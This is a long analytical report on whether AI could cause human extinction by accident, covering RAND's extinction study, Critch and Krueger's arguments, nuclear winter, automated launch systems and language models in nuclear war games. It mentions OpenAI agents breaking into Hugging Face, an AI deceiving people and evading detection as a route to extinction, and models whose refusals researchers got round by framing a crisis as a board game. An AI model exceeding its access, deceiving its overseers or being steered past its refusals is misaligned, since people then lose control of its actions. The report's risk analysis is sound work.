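If shutting down a system would kill 10,000 people and a fault in it could kill all 8 billion, a shutdown would be worth it whenever the probability of the fault killing everyone was above 1 in 800,000. People who took the threat seriously would therefore have little reason to wait, even if they depended on the system this much. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Operators who followed this rule might shut the system down at every strange reading, and they would probably stop following it after a few false alarms that killed people.

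C rises as people depend more on a service. If food, water and medicine all depended on one system and nobody could supply them without it, shutting it down might itself cause a catastrophe. A working off switch would then be a remedy only if people had prepared a replacement.

### Cannot stop and do not stop

Knight could have disconnected its system from the market while its technicians looked for the fault, but left it trading. The SEC found that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Once Slammer was spreading, by contrast, people had no realistic way to save most of the vulnerable machines, although installing the update beforehand would have protected them.

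Critch and Krueger call a technology unstoppable only if humanity would fail to stop it even if everyone agreed to try. A dangerous system would not be unstoppable if governments could shut it down but were arguing about who should go first. The bottle factory would not count either, because the owner could have stopped it as soon as he realised he should.

Not knowing how to stop a system is different from not agreeing to stop it. Anyone can turn the dial of a safe, but a person who doesn't know the combination can open it only by luck. If all of humanity agreed that a process had to stop and nobody could work out how in time, it would be natural to call the process unstoppable. The definition assumes that people agree, but not that they know how to stop the process.

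Critch and Krueger call AI "extinctive" if it leads humanity to an extinction that people could have prevented at any point. They set this case aside and describe such an extinction as "somehow willful", but that description fits many coordination failures poorly. For example, two countries might each keep a dangerous system running for fear of falling behind the other, without either wanting anyone to die.

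### Which reading the argument needs

The accident argument needs only the broader reading, which also counts a failure to agree in time, because humanity would be just as extinct as if no shutdown had been possible. The no-remedy factor is therefore a sum:

P(no remedy | power and accident) = P(people cannot stop it) + P(people could stop it but do not).

Both probabilities on the right are also conditional on a system having lethal power and an accident having begun. Anyone arguing that a system is prepotent, or that no human choice could prevent the disaster once it had begun, needs the stricter reading.

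The broader reading makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the argument then depends on how people behave in an emergency. The response to the Slammer worm gives some reason for optimism, because many sites blocked its traffic within an hour without a worldwide agreement. But the worm was overloading each site's network, so each had its own reason to act. Cooperation would be harder if one country had to give up a valuable system mainly to protect others.

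We can't estimate from these cases how often people would fail to stop a lethal process, because neither the trading programs nor the worm was built to control anything lethal. Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice and contain the problem is more plausible for slow, visible harm than for harm that becomes irreversible before anyone identifies its source.

Even a temporary failure to cooperate could make a disaster impossible to stop. As the disaster grew worse, the survivors would probably become more willing to act, but they might have fewer engineers, working laboratories and power stations. For example, if a shutdown would work only in the first three weeks and governments argued about it for a month, they would agree too late.

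## What it would take to kill everyone

A disaster that people fail to stop in time may still end before it has killed everyone. The completeness premise is that it would kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in shelters. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

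The condition about children allows for a delay, because a handful of survivors who could not reproduce might live for decades, and humanity would not be extinct until the last of them died. Sienicki and Sienicki add that their deaths would complete the extinction only under certain assumptions about human biology and the remaining technology.

### RAND's three routes

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

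The researchers tried to refute their hypothesis by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario could be plausible enough to worry about without being conclusive.

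Vermeer and his colleagues found no way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not directly reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. If the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Researchers disagree about whether some people could survive an impact of that size, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, so a smaller event is even less certain to kill everyone.

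Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer reports that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

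The climate results were the most worrying. Ordinary global warming would leave places to live, even if people had to move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that releasing a quantity smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year could leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, although the researchers thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

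### Counting the survivors

Suppose that a disease reaches a share a of the world's population N and kills a share c of the people it reaches. The number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − a × c).

A disease that reached all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer gives the same example and says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.64 million, or about 99.99994 per cent.

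No recorded epidemic has come close to killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same death rate worldwide would leave 820 million people alive. He also reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Once a disease is extremely lethal, the number of survivors depends mostly on how many people it fails to infect. If it killed everyone it infected but never infected one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive.

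The total number of survivors can be misleading, because a few thousand people can rebuild a population only if they can find one another. Suppose that one person in 10,000 survives a pandemic because of rare natural resistance. A city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors, but nine out of ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. If people instead survived because the disease never reached their island, whole communities would remain, along with their farms and tools. These survivors would have much better prospects, even if there were fewer of them.

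The Sociable quotes the RAND report as saying that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The researchers also considered combined attacks. A pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if somebody launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. An attacker could plan such a combination, but an accident would produce it only by coincidence or if one disaster caused the other.

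Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered diseases. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next century. Others whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites consider extinction by this route possible but extremely unlikely, and critics have called Ord's figure too high.

### The four requirements

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction:

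1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the key physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". In the passage The Sociable quotes, the report makes the slightly weaker claim that extinction would not be "a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and adds that such an actor would still face significant constraints.

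For example, a disease that nobody directs spreads through the people within its reach and eventually runs out of new hosts. To kill everyone, something would have to find the communities that had escaped and go after them. A person or machine trying to kill everyone would have a reason to do this, but an unintended process would not. The fourth requirement arises because this effort would have to continue after most of the people who run power stations and data centres were dead.

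If RAND is right, an automated system could not cause human extinction by accident through any of the three routes RAND studied. It might start an epidemic or a war by mistake, but it could not go on to kill everyone by mistake.

RAND uses "accident" to mean that no person or machine wanted extinction. Here, an extinction is also accidental if people unintentionally create a machine that wants it. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, so his conclusion, even if correct, doesn't rule out this kind of accident. But a machine that could deceive people for a long time, control industrial systems and then manage without human help would be the power-seeking agent of the better-known argument.

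RAND's case is also weaker for the greenhouse gases, because they would warm everywhere, including remote islands, without having to be aimed at anyone. The Sociable reports a different reason to think this route requires intent, which is that production on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers. But concealment is necessary only if people would otherwise stop the production, so this is a doubt about the no-remedy premise. People do not always stop harm they can see, and they have kept emitting carbon dioxide for decades after learning that it warms the planet.

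Governments have also acted quickly at times. Critch and Krueger give the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the damage in 1973, and 14 years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFC production. Governments would have an even stronger reason to agree if a gas was about to make the planet uninhabitable and they found out in time.

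### Losing control first

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control of humanity. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which by the reply's count killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's population of 9 million. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

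This is a reasonable objection to a study of hostile superintelligence, but it gives much less support to the claim that extinction could happen by accident. It holds that extinction could follow "if desired", so it still relies on an objective. People can also surrender only to something that accepts surrender. An occupying army stops bombing when it gets what it wants, but a malfunctioning system may not detect that anyone has given up. If an AI took control without aiming to kill people, the result would be disempowerment rather than extinction.

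The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This matters for accidents too, because even if none of the three could kill everyone, another might.

### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger offer a better reply, the human fragility argument. People can live only under quite specific physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, a suitable temperature and air pressure, low radiation, and complex food that they can digest, and their air and water must be free of many poisons. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to stay alive.

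A prepotent system's unstoppable changes to the Earth might not be fatal at first. But Critch and Krueger argue that many kinds of change, if they kept building up, would eventually remove something humans need to survive. They consider any particular route to extinction unlikely, but think the chance of at least one occurring is much higher.

A rough calculation shows how this works. The list above contains seven conditions. If a transformation had a 5 per cent chance of violating each one, and these chances were independent, the probability of violating at least one would be

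1 − (1 − 0.05)⁷ ≈ 0.30.

The chances are not independent, because a large temperature change would also affect water and food. If the same changes tend to violate several conditions at once, the probability of violating at least one is lower than 30 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why ruling out the most obvious danger is not enough.

RAND asked whether a deliberate attempt to kill everyone could succeed. For diseases, the difficulty was that somebody would have to find the last few communities. A lasting change to the environment would reach them without a search. If the air became unbreathable, the system responsible would kill people even on an island that no ship had visited for years, without ever detecting them. That system might, for example, be an economy of machines that gradually displaced people and did not need oxygen. RAND's finding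 about greenhouse gases is evidence that such an environmental change is physically possible.

People might still survive in sealed shelters, as submarine crews do, as long as they could produce food and repair the equipment. Humanity would then go extinct only if the shelters failed before conditions outside improved. A slow change would also give people more time to prepare. But a shelter for several thousand people would need a small industry to support it, and the change would not stop on its own if the system causing it kept running.

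### Are deployed systems like random planets?

Critch and Krueger argue by comparison with an arbitrarily chosen planet, where people would almost certainly be unable to live. They think an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would probably be just as deadly, because it would turn the Earth into a place that nobody had chosen as suitable for human life.

But people do not deploy systems at random. They build them for human purposes, test them, and discard many that behave badly. The system would also begin with a habitable Earth, whereas a random planet has no such starting point. Let π(s) be the probability that people deploy a prepotent system s, given that they deploy one, and let u(s) be 1 if that system would make the Earth unsurvivable and 0 if it would not. The risk is then

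P(unsurvivable | prepotent) = Σ π(s) × u(s),

where the sum covers all possible prepotent systems. The planet comparison gives every system equal weight. It may be right that u(s) is 1 for most of them, but this says little about the systems people would actually choose.

Critch and Krueger recognise this. They say the danger depends on the distribution from which the system is drawn, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. Their formal statement covers systems deployed without any effort to make them safe. They do not claim to know how much effort would be enough.

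Selection protects people only from dangers they look for. Manufacturers chose CFCs for refrigerators partly because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable, and anyone testing a refrigerator in a kitchen would have found them safe. But CFCs were causing damage in the upper atmosphere, where nobody had thought to check. Developers of an AI system might similarly remove every fault that appeared in their tests and miss a slow effect on the rest of the world.

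The comparison with a random planet therefore exaggerates the danger, though ordinary testing may not remove it. The comparison also applies only once a system is prepotent. CFCs were not prepotent, because people could stop making them and avoid most of the harm once they knew about it.

Research on accidents does not settle how effective the selection would be. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures should be expected in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They also cite research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. A prepotent system, however, would have to keep the Earth habitable indefinitely.

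### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied disaster that reaches people far from where it begins. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail in what is called a nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Xia and co-authors (2022), who estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

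*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that the same 2022 projections range from 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food two years after the war. The range is wide because the result depends on how much soot the fires produce and how people respond. Some of the people without enough food might still survive if others shared with them or found new sources of food.

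The amount of soot is in dispute. Reisner and co-authors (2019) predicted that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022), which studies a severe case with 150 million tonnes of soot, points out that nobody has observed a nuclear winter. Researchers must rely on climate models, and they are also unsure how many cities would burn and how far trade and industry would break down.

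Even the highest estimate falls far short of extinction. If 5.3 billion people starved and the explosions killed several hundred million more, well over a billion would survive, at least 200,000 times the 5,000 used in the earlier calculation.

The health study also shows why it is wrong to add up the deaths from different hazards. Several disasters at once can kill more people than one, but they will often kill the same people. For example, nuclear war could damage the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. In one scenario, the researchers projected about 17,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over 100 years, but only about 1,100 after allowing for the people who would already have died in the famine.

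Another reason famine is unlikely to kill everyone is that each death leaves more stored food for the survivors. If a country's stores would feed its whole population for six months, they would in principle feed 1 per cent of the population for 50 years. In practice much of the food would spoil, and people might fight over it or be unable to move it to the survivors, but demand for it would still fall as the population did.

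Isolation protects less against nuclear winter than against disease, because soot would reduce sunlight and rainfall in both hemispheres. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) examines how New Zealand could feed itself in such conditions. It assumes that all the country's trade would stop, even with Australia, and ignores food stockpiled for export because those stocks would help only temporarily. Cold-tolerant crops are an option because a nuclear winter would reduce harvests but not necessarily end them.

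*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a much worse case, in which the United States has lost all its crops, fish and wild plants and cannot trade. The country would have to produce food industrially before its stores ran out. According to the study, its large reserves would give it time to do this, and its varied industries might mostly keep going without imports. The study also considers it unlikely that a nuclear winter, climate change or widespread biological warfare would have such extreme effects.

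The table compares the main routes. It leaves out the question of how likely each one is to begin.

| Route | Reaches isolated people without being sent after them? | Weakens as people die? |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Only if travellers, animals or goods carry it there | Usually, as infected people meet fewer others |
| Nuclear winter | Yes, though more severely in some places than others | Yes, because the survivors need less food |
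| Powerful greenhouse gases | Yes | No, if enough gas is already in the air |
| Lasting change by a prepotent system | Depends on the change | Depends on whether the system needs people |

An accident could most plausibly kill everyone if it resembled the third row of the table, because heat and poisoned air do not become less dangerous when there are fewer people. However, the available evidence on AI mostly concerns systems that might start a war or help cause an epidemic, and both tend to leave survivors.

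### From collapse to extinction

The survivors of a catastrophe might die out later because they lacked the industries and institutions that once protected them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. He notes that several of the Earth's great extinctions probably had more than one cause. When the asteroid struck at the end of the Cretaceous, for instance, huge volcanic eruptions had already put life under stress.

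Suppose that survivors need T years to recover, and that in each of those years there is a chance r of another disaster that would kill all of them. The probability that they die out before recovering is

1 − (1 − r)^T.

The record of early humans is a starting point for estimating r. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes at less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of dying out during a 1,000-year recovery would be about 0.1 per cent. Most of that record predates farming, so people have survived for very long periods without anything like modern civilisation.

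But survivors of a modern catastrophe might be much worse off. Early humans knew how to live off the land and were spread over large areas. A few thousand former city-dwellers in one valley could all die in a single bad winter. If r were 1 in 1,000, the chance of dying out within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. The chance of extinction therefore depends mainly on how vulnerable the survivors are, where they live and whether the original disaster is still going on. Researchers have studied what might lead to recovery or extinction after a collapse, but they can't measure r because industrial society has never collapsed worldwide.

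ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that total extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several of these threats combined. Collapse could lead to extinction, but only with further misfortune or continuing damage to the environment.

### Arguing for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki want anyone who predicts extinction to account for the whole route. They break a typical one into seven stages:

1. AI contributes to a hazardous process.
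2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People fail to intervene effectively.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve or recover what they need.
7. Humanity becomes extinct or suffers another permanent loss.

The stages may occur in a different order, and some may happen together, but each transition needs its own evidence.

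Real incidents provide evidence for some of the early steps towards extinction. OpenAI's agents had unintended effects when they broke into Hugging Face, and the Slammer worm spread across the world faster than people could respond. Neither incident led to a catastrophe for civilisation. The nearest evidence on whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction comes from models of famine and from the survival of early humans, and most of it suggests that some people would survive.

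Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against counting safeguards as separate when they could all fail together. The same applies to isolated communities. If ten remote islands depend on the same imported fuel and medicine, one failure could endanger all of them, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate chances of survival. Ten islands that grow their own food and have little contact with one another offer much better protection against an epidemic, but they would all still be exposed to a change in the atmosphere.

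Blocking one transition may stop a particular route but leave others open, and researchers using the step-by-step method can assess only the routes they have thought of. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that technologies nobody has yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of human extinction. That is a reason not to treat RAND's three routes as a complete list. But an unknown technology is not evidence for the completeness premise until somebody can explain how it would reach everyone.

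Surveys cannot supply the missing step either. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of 2,778 AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for these estimates. Some people in the industry use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, which could leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

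## Automated nuclear launch as a test case

An automatic nuclear launch system is the most familiar example of a machine that could kill on a vast scale without being intelligent. People who worry about limited AI systems use it, and so do people who think fears of superintelligence are exaggerated. The Soviet Union built part of such a system, and both superpowers had false alarms that might have triggered one.

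### The doomsday machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, linked through a computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

Kahn used the machine as a thought experiment about deterrence. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria, and he accepted that a good design might make accidents improbable. But he rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people and give nobody a chance to intervene.

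In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine. A deranged American general sends bombers to attack the country, nobody can recall one of them, and its bomb triggers the machine. The Soviet leaders had planned to announce the machine a few days later, so it had deterred no one. The general wanted a war and the Soviet leaders wanted to prevent one, but none of them wanted everyone to die. The extinction would therefore count as an accident in this report, although the attack that led to it was deliberate.

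In their Noema essay, Richards and his co-authors use the film's machine to argue that flawed AI is more likely than superintelligent AI to cause such a disaster. They think everyone can probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command. But they concede only that millions might die, far fewer than accidental extinction would require.

They also expect people to have chances to intervene while governments are still building such weapons. Intervening depends on someone outside the project knowing about it. The Soviet leaders in the film kept their machine secret, and the real Soviet Union did the same.

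### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, came into service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call it semi-autonomous in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. It would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear attack, and if it could not reach the high command, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system.

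Former Soviet officers have described more of the steps. Leaders would first switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, while the system checked its links to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, a few duty officers in a protected bunker could launch command rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

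After the American analyst Bruce Blair drew public attention to Perimeter in 1993, some former officials said it could launch with nobody alive to approve it. Others, including Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, said that its duty officers had to take the last step and that the Soviet leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Most historians accept the second account. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot inspect it or tell how Russia may have changed it since.

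Even if people take the last step, they may have little control. The officers would be underground, cut off from their commanders and under orders written for that situation. They could refuse, but they would have little information to help them decide whether they should.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made an accidental war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, a leader might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If Yarynich was right, automating part of the process took pressure off the leaders deciding whether to launch, and could have reduced the risk overall.

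A state might also automate a nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that a threat to start a nuclear war lacks credibility if carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. They ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public to test whether automation changes this. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened countries such as the United Kingdom with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated the threatened launch.

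How people answer a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a government would do in a war. But the finding identifies a motive for building such a system, and the motive makes the system more dangerous. An automated threat is believable because the people who made it can no longer call it off, so they can't stop it after a false alarm either.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attacks on Washington.

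### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Somebody had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Within about six minutes officers had checked the satellites and radar stations directly and found no missiles. NORAD later set up a separate site for testing.

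The next alarm had an even more mundane cause, a faulty computer chip reportedly worth 46 cents. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. The messages had the form of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Screens showed two missiles, then hundreds, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers changed erratically, the displays at different command posts did not match, and the sensors showed no attack. The fault came back three days later, while engineers were still looking for it.

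On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Its detectors had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later said that he had not been sure the alarm was false.

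Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to report to his superiors, who might have doubted the warning themselves, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong. But if he had reported the attack as real, Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond, less than four weeks after their forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

### What a machine would have done

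Whether a machine would have launched in each of the three cases depends on what its designers had programmed it to treat as an attack.

A machine that launched whenever the main warning display showed incoming missiles would probably have fired in all three cases. The software test, the chip and the sunlight each caused at least one screen to show what looked like the start of a war.

A machine that read satellites and radar directly, and needed both to agree, would probably not have launched. Officers made roughly this check in 1979. A machine that took both readings from one downstream computer would lack this protection, because a single fault there could make them agree. None of the three alarms would have come close to triggering a machine that required nuclear explosions on its own territory, as Perimeter reportedly did.

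Several of the checks that worked in these cases could have been programmed. Designers can require two independent sensors or reject a count that jumps from two to hundreds. Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning is harder to automate, because it rested on a view of how a rational enemy would behave. A programmer could write a rule that ignores attacks by fewer than ten missiles, but only if someone thought of it in advance. People in the chain had the advantage that they could doubt the warning for reasons nobody had listed beforehand.

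Human error also caused some of the trouble. Someone put the test data into the live system in 1979, and engineers had designed test messages that looked like warnings. Automating the decision would not have removed these mistakes, because people would also have built and maintained the automated system.

Three good outcomes are also a very small sample. If q is the chance that an alarm of this kind leads to a launch, the chance that three in a row end safely is

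(1 − q)³.

Even if q were one half, this would happen one time in eight, so the outcomes do not show that people are reliable. The cases are not a random selection either. If one of them had ended in nuclear war, far fewer people would be left to study it. Governments may also have kept other alarms secret. The two American alarms reached people in the same military system within seven months of each other, so they are hardly independent tests of human judgement.

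The causes are better evidence than the outcomes. They show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect, through faults ordinary enough that similar ones are likely to recur. This supports the accident premise for a machine that relies on a single source of warning, but much less for one with a stricter trigger.

### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed on the need for human control over the decision itself. India's delegate told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News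 India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Governments have found it harder to agree on a common text. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

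Three of the six had already pledged not to let machines launch their missiles, so these votes do not prove that the six want automated launch. The resolution also applies to the whole command network, including the parts that process warnings, and a government could accept human control of a launch but refuse international demands about its computers. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI, arguing that it might lead to centralised global control of the technology.

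General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, describes this resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between states, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

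Such a pledge is also hard for anyone outside the government to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its command system requires a person's approval. A government could also change the software in a crisis without telling anyone.

### Where AI is entering the system

The more immediate use of AI is in handling information before a launch decision. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command network, and that AI could improve how the network processes, verifies and presents information.

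Better processing might have prevented some of the earlier alarms. A program that compared the message lines in 1980 could have spotted within seconds that the missile counts made no sense. But AI could also introduce new faults. Klare reports that some experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to hasty launch decisions.

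The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it. It wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for possible failures.

### Language models in war games

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how leading language models behave in nuclear crises. The models played the leaders of opposing states in seven scenarios, with different types of crisis and different stakes. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which included proposing a ceasefire, waging all-out conventional war, using a tactical nuclear weapon against a military target and, at the top, attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games.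 Full-scale attacks on cities were rare, but no model chose to give way to its opponent.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that models trained on human writing have absorbed the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. They do not show how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis, because there were only twenty-one games, the designers chose the crises and the options, and a model may treat an exercise as fiction. Human players also take risks in war games that they might not take with real weapons.

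*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests how the prompt's language affects such recommendations. Nine models played Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Each round, both countries chose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that eliminated the opponent and ended the game). The researchers kept the events before the tenth round the same across languages, so any difference in that round came from the language. The rest of the paper's title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike.

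Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so it need not fear retaliation, and launching is always its best move under the game's rules. A model that launches may therefore just be playing well. The researchers presented the crisis as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. Those refusals are mildly reassuring, but a change of framing can easily get round them.

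The influence of language matters more than the number of launches. Whether a strike is justified does not depend on whether an officer asks about it in English or Japanese, so a model whose answer changes with the language could give officers different advice about the same facts without their knowing why. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and escalation, cites earlier research showing that models are also sensitive to the formatting of a prompt.

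None of these experiments gave a model control of a weapon, and they are not evidence that any government intends to do so. They are more relevant to the advice a model might give to someone who does control one.

### When the decision is human in name

A person can hold the authority to launch and still have little influence over the result. For a system that only gives warnings or advice,

P(mistaken launch) = P(false alarm) × P(people approve a launch | false alarm).

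Human control is supposed to keep the second factor small. It does so only if people sometimes reject the system's output, and they need a reason to do that. In 1979 officers could check the warning with the radar stations. If an AI system had already combined the satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment, and the officers had no time to examine each source, they would have nothing to compare the assessment with.

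A confident assessment can also mislead people who misunderstand what its accuracy means. Suppose that a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. On a day when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

About 999 in 1,000 such alarms would be false, even though an official might describe the system as 99.9 per cent accurate. During a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be 1 in 100, the same alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. The right response therefore depends on a judgement about the political situation, which the sensors cannot provide and Petrov had to make himself. A system that also estimated the enemy's intentions would make that judgement for him, and he might not be able to see how it was made.

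Trust would probably grow with experience. Petrov was sceptical partly because the satellite system was new. An officer whose AI system had correctly dismissed hundreds of false alarms would have good reason to believe it when it reported an attack, but those successes would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a situation it had never encountered. Overruling the system would also be a heavy personal risk, since an officer who dismissed a correct warning might leave the country unable to respond.

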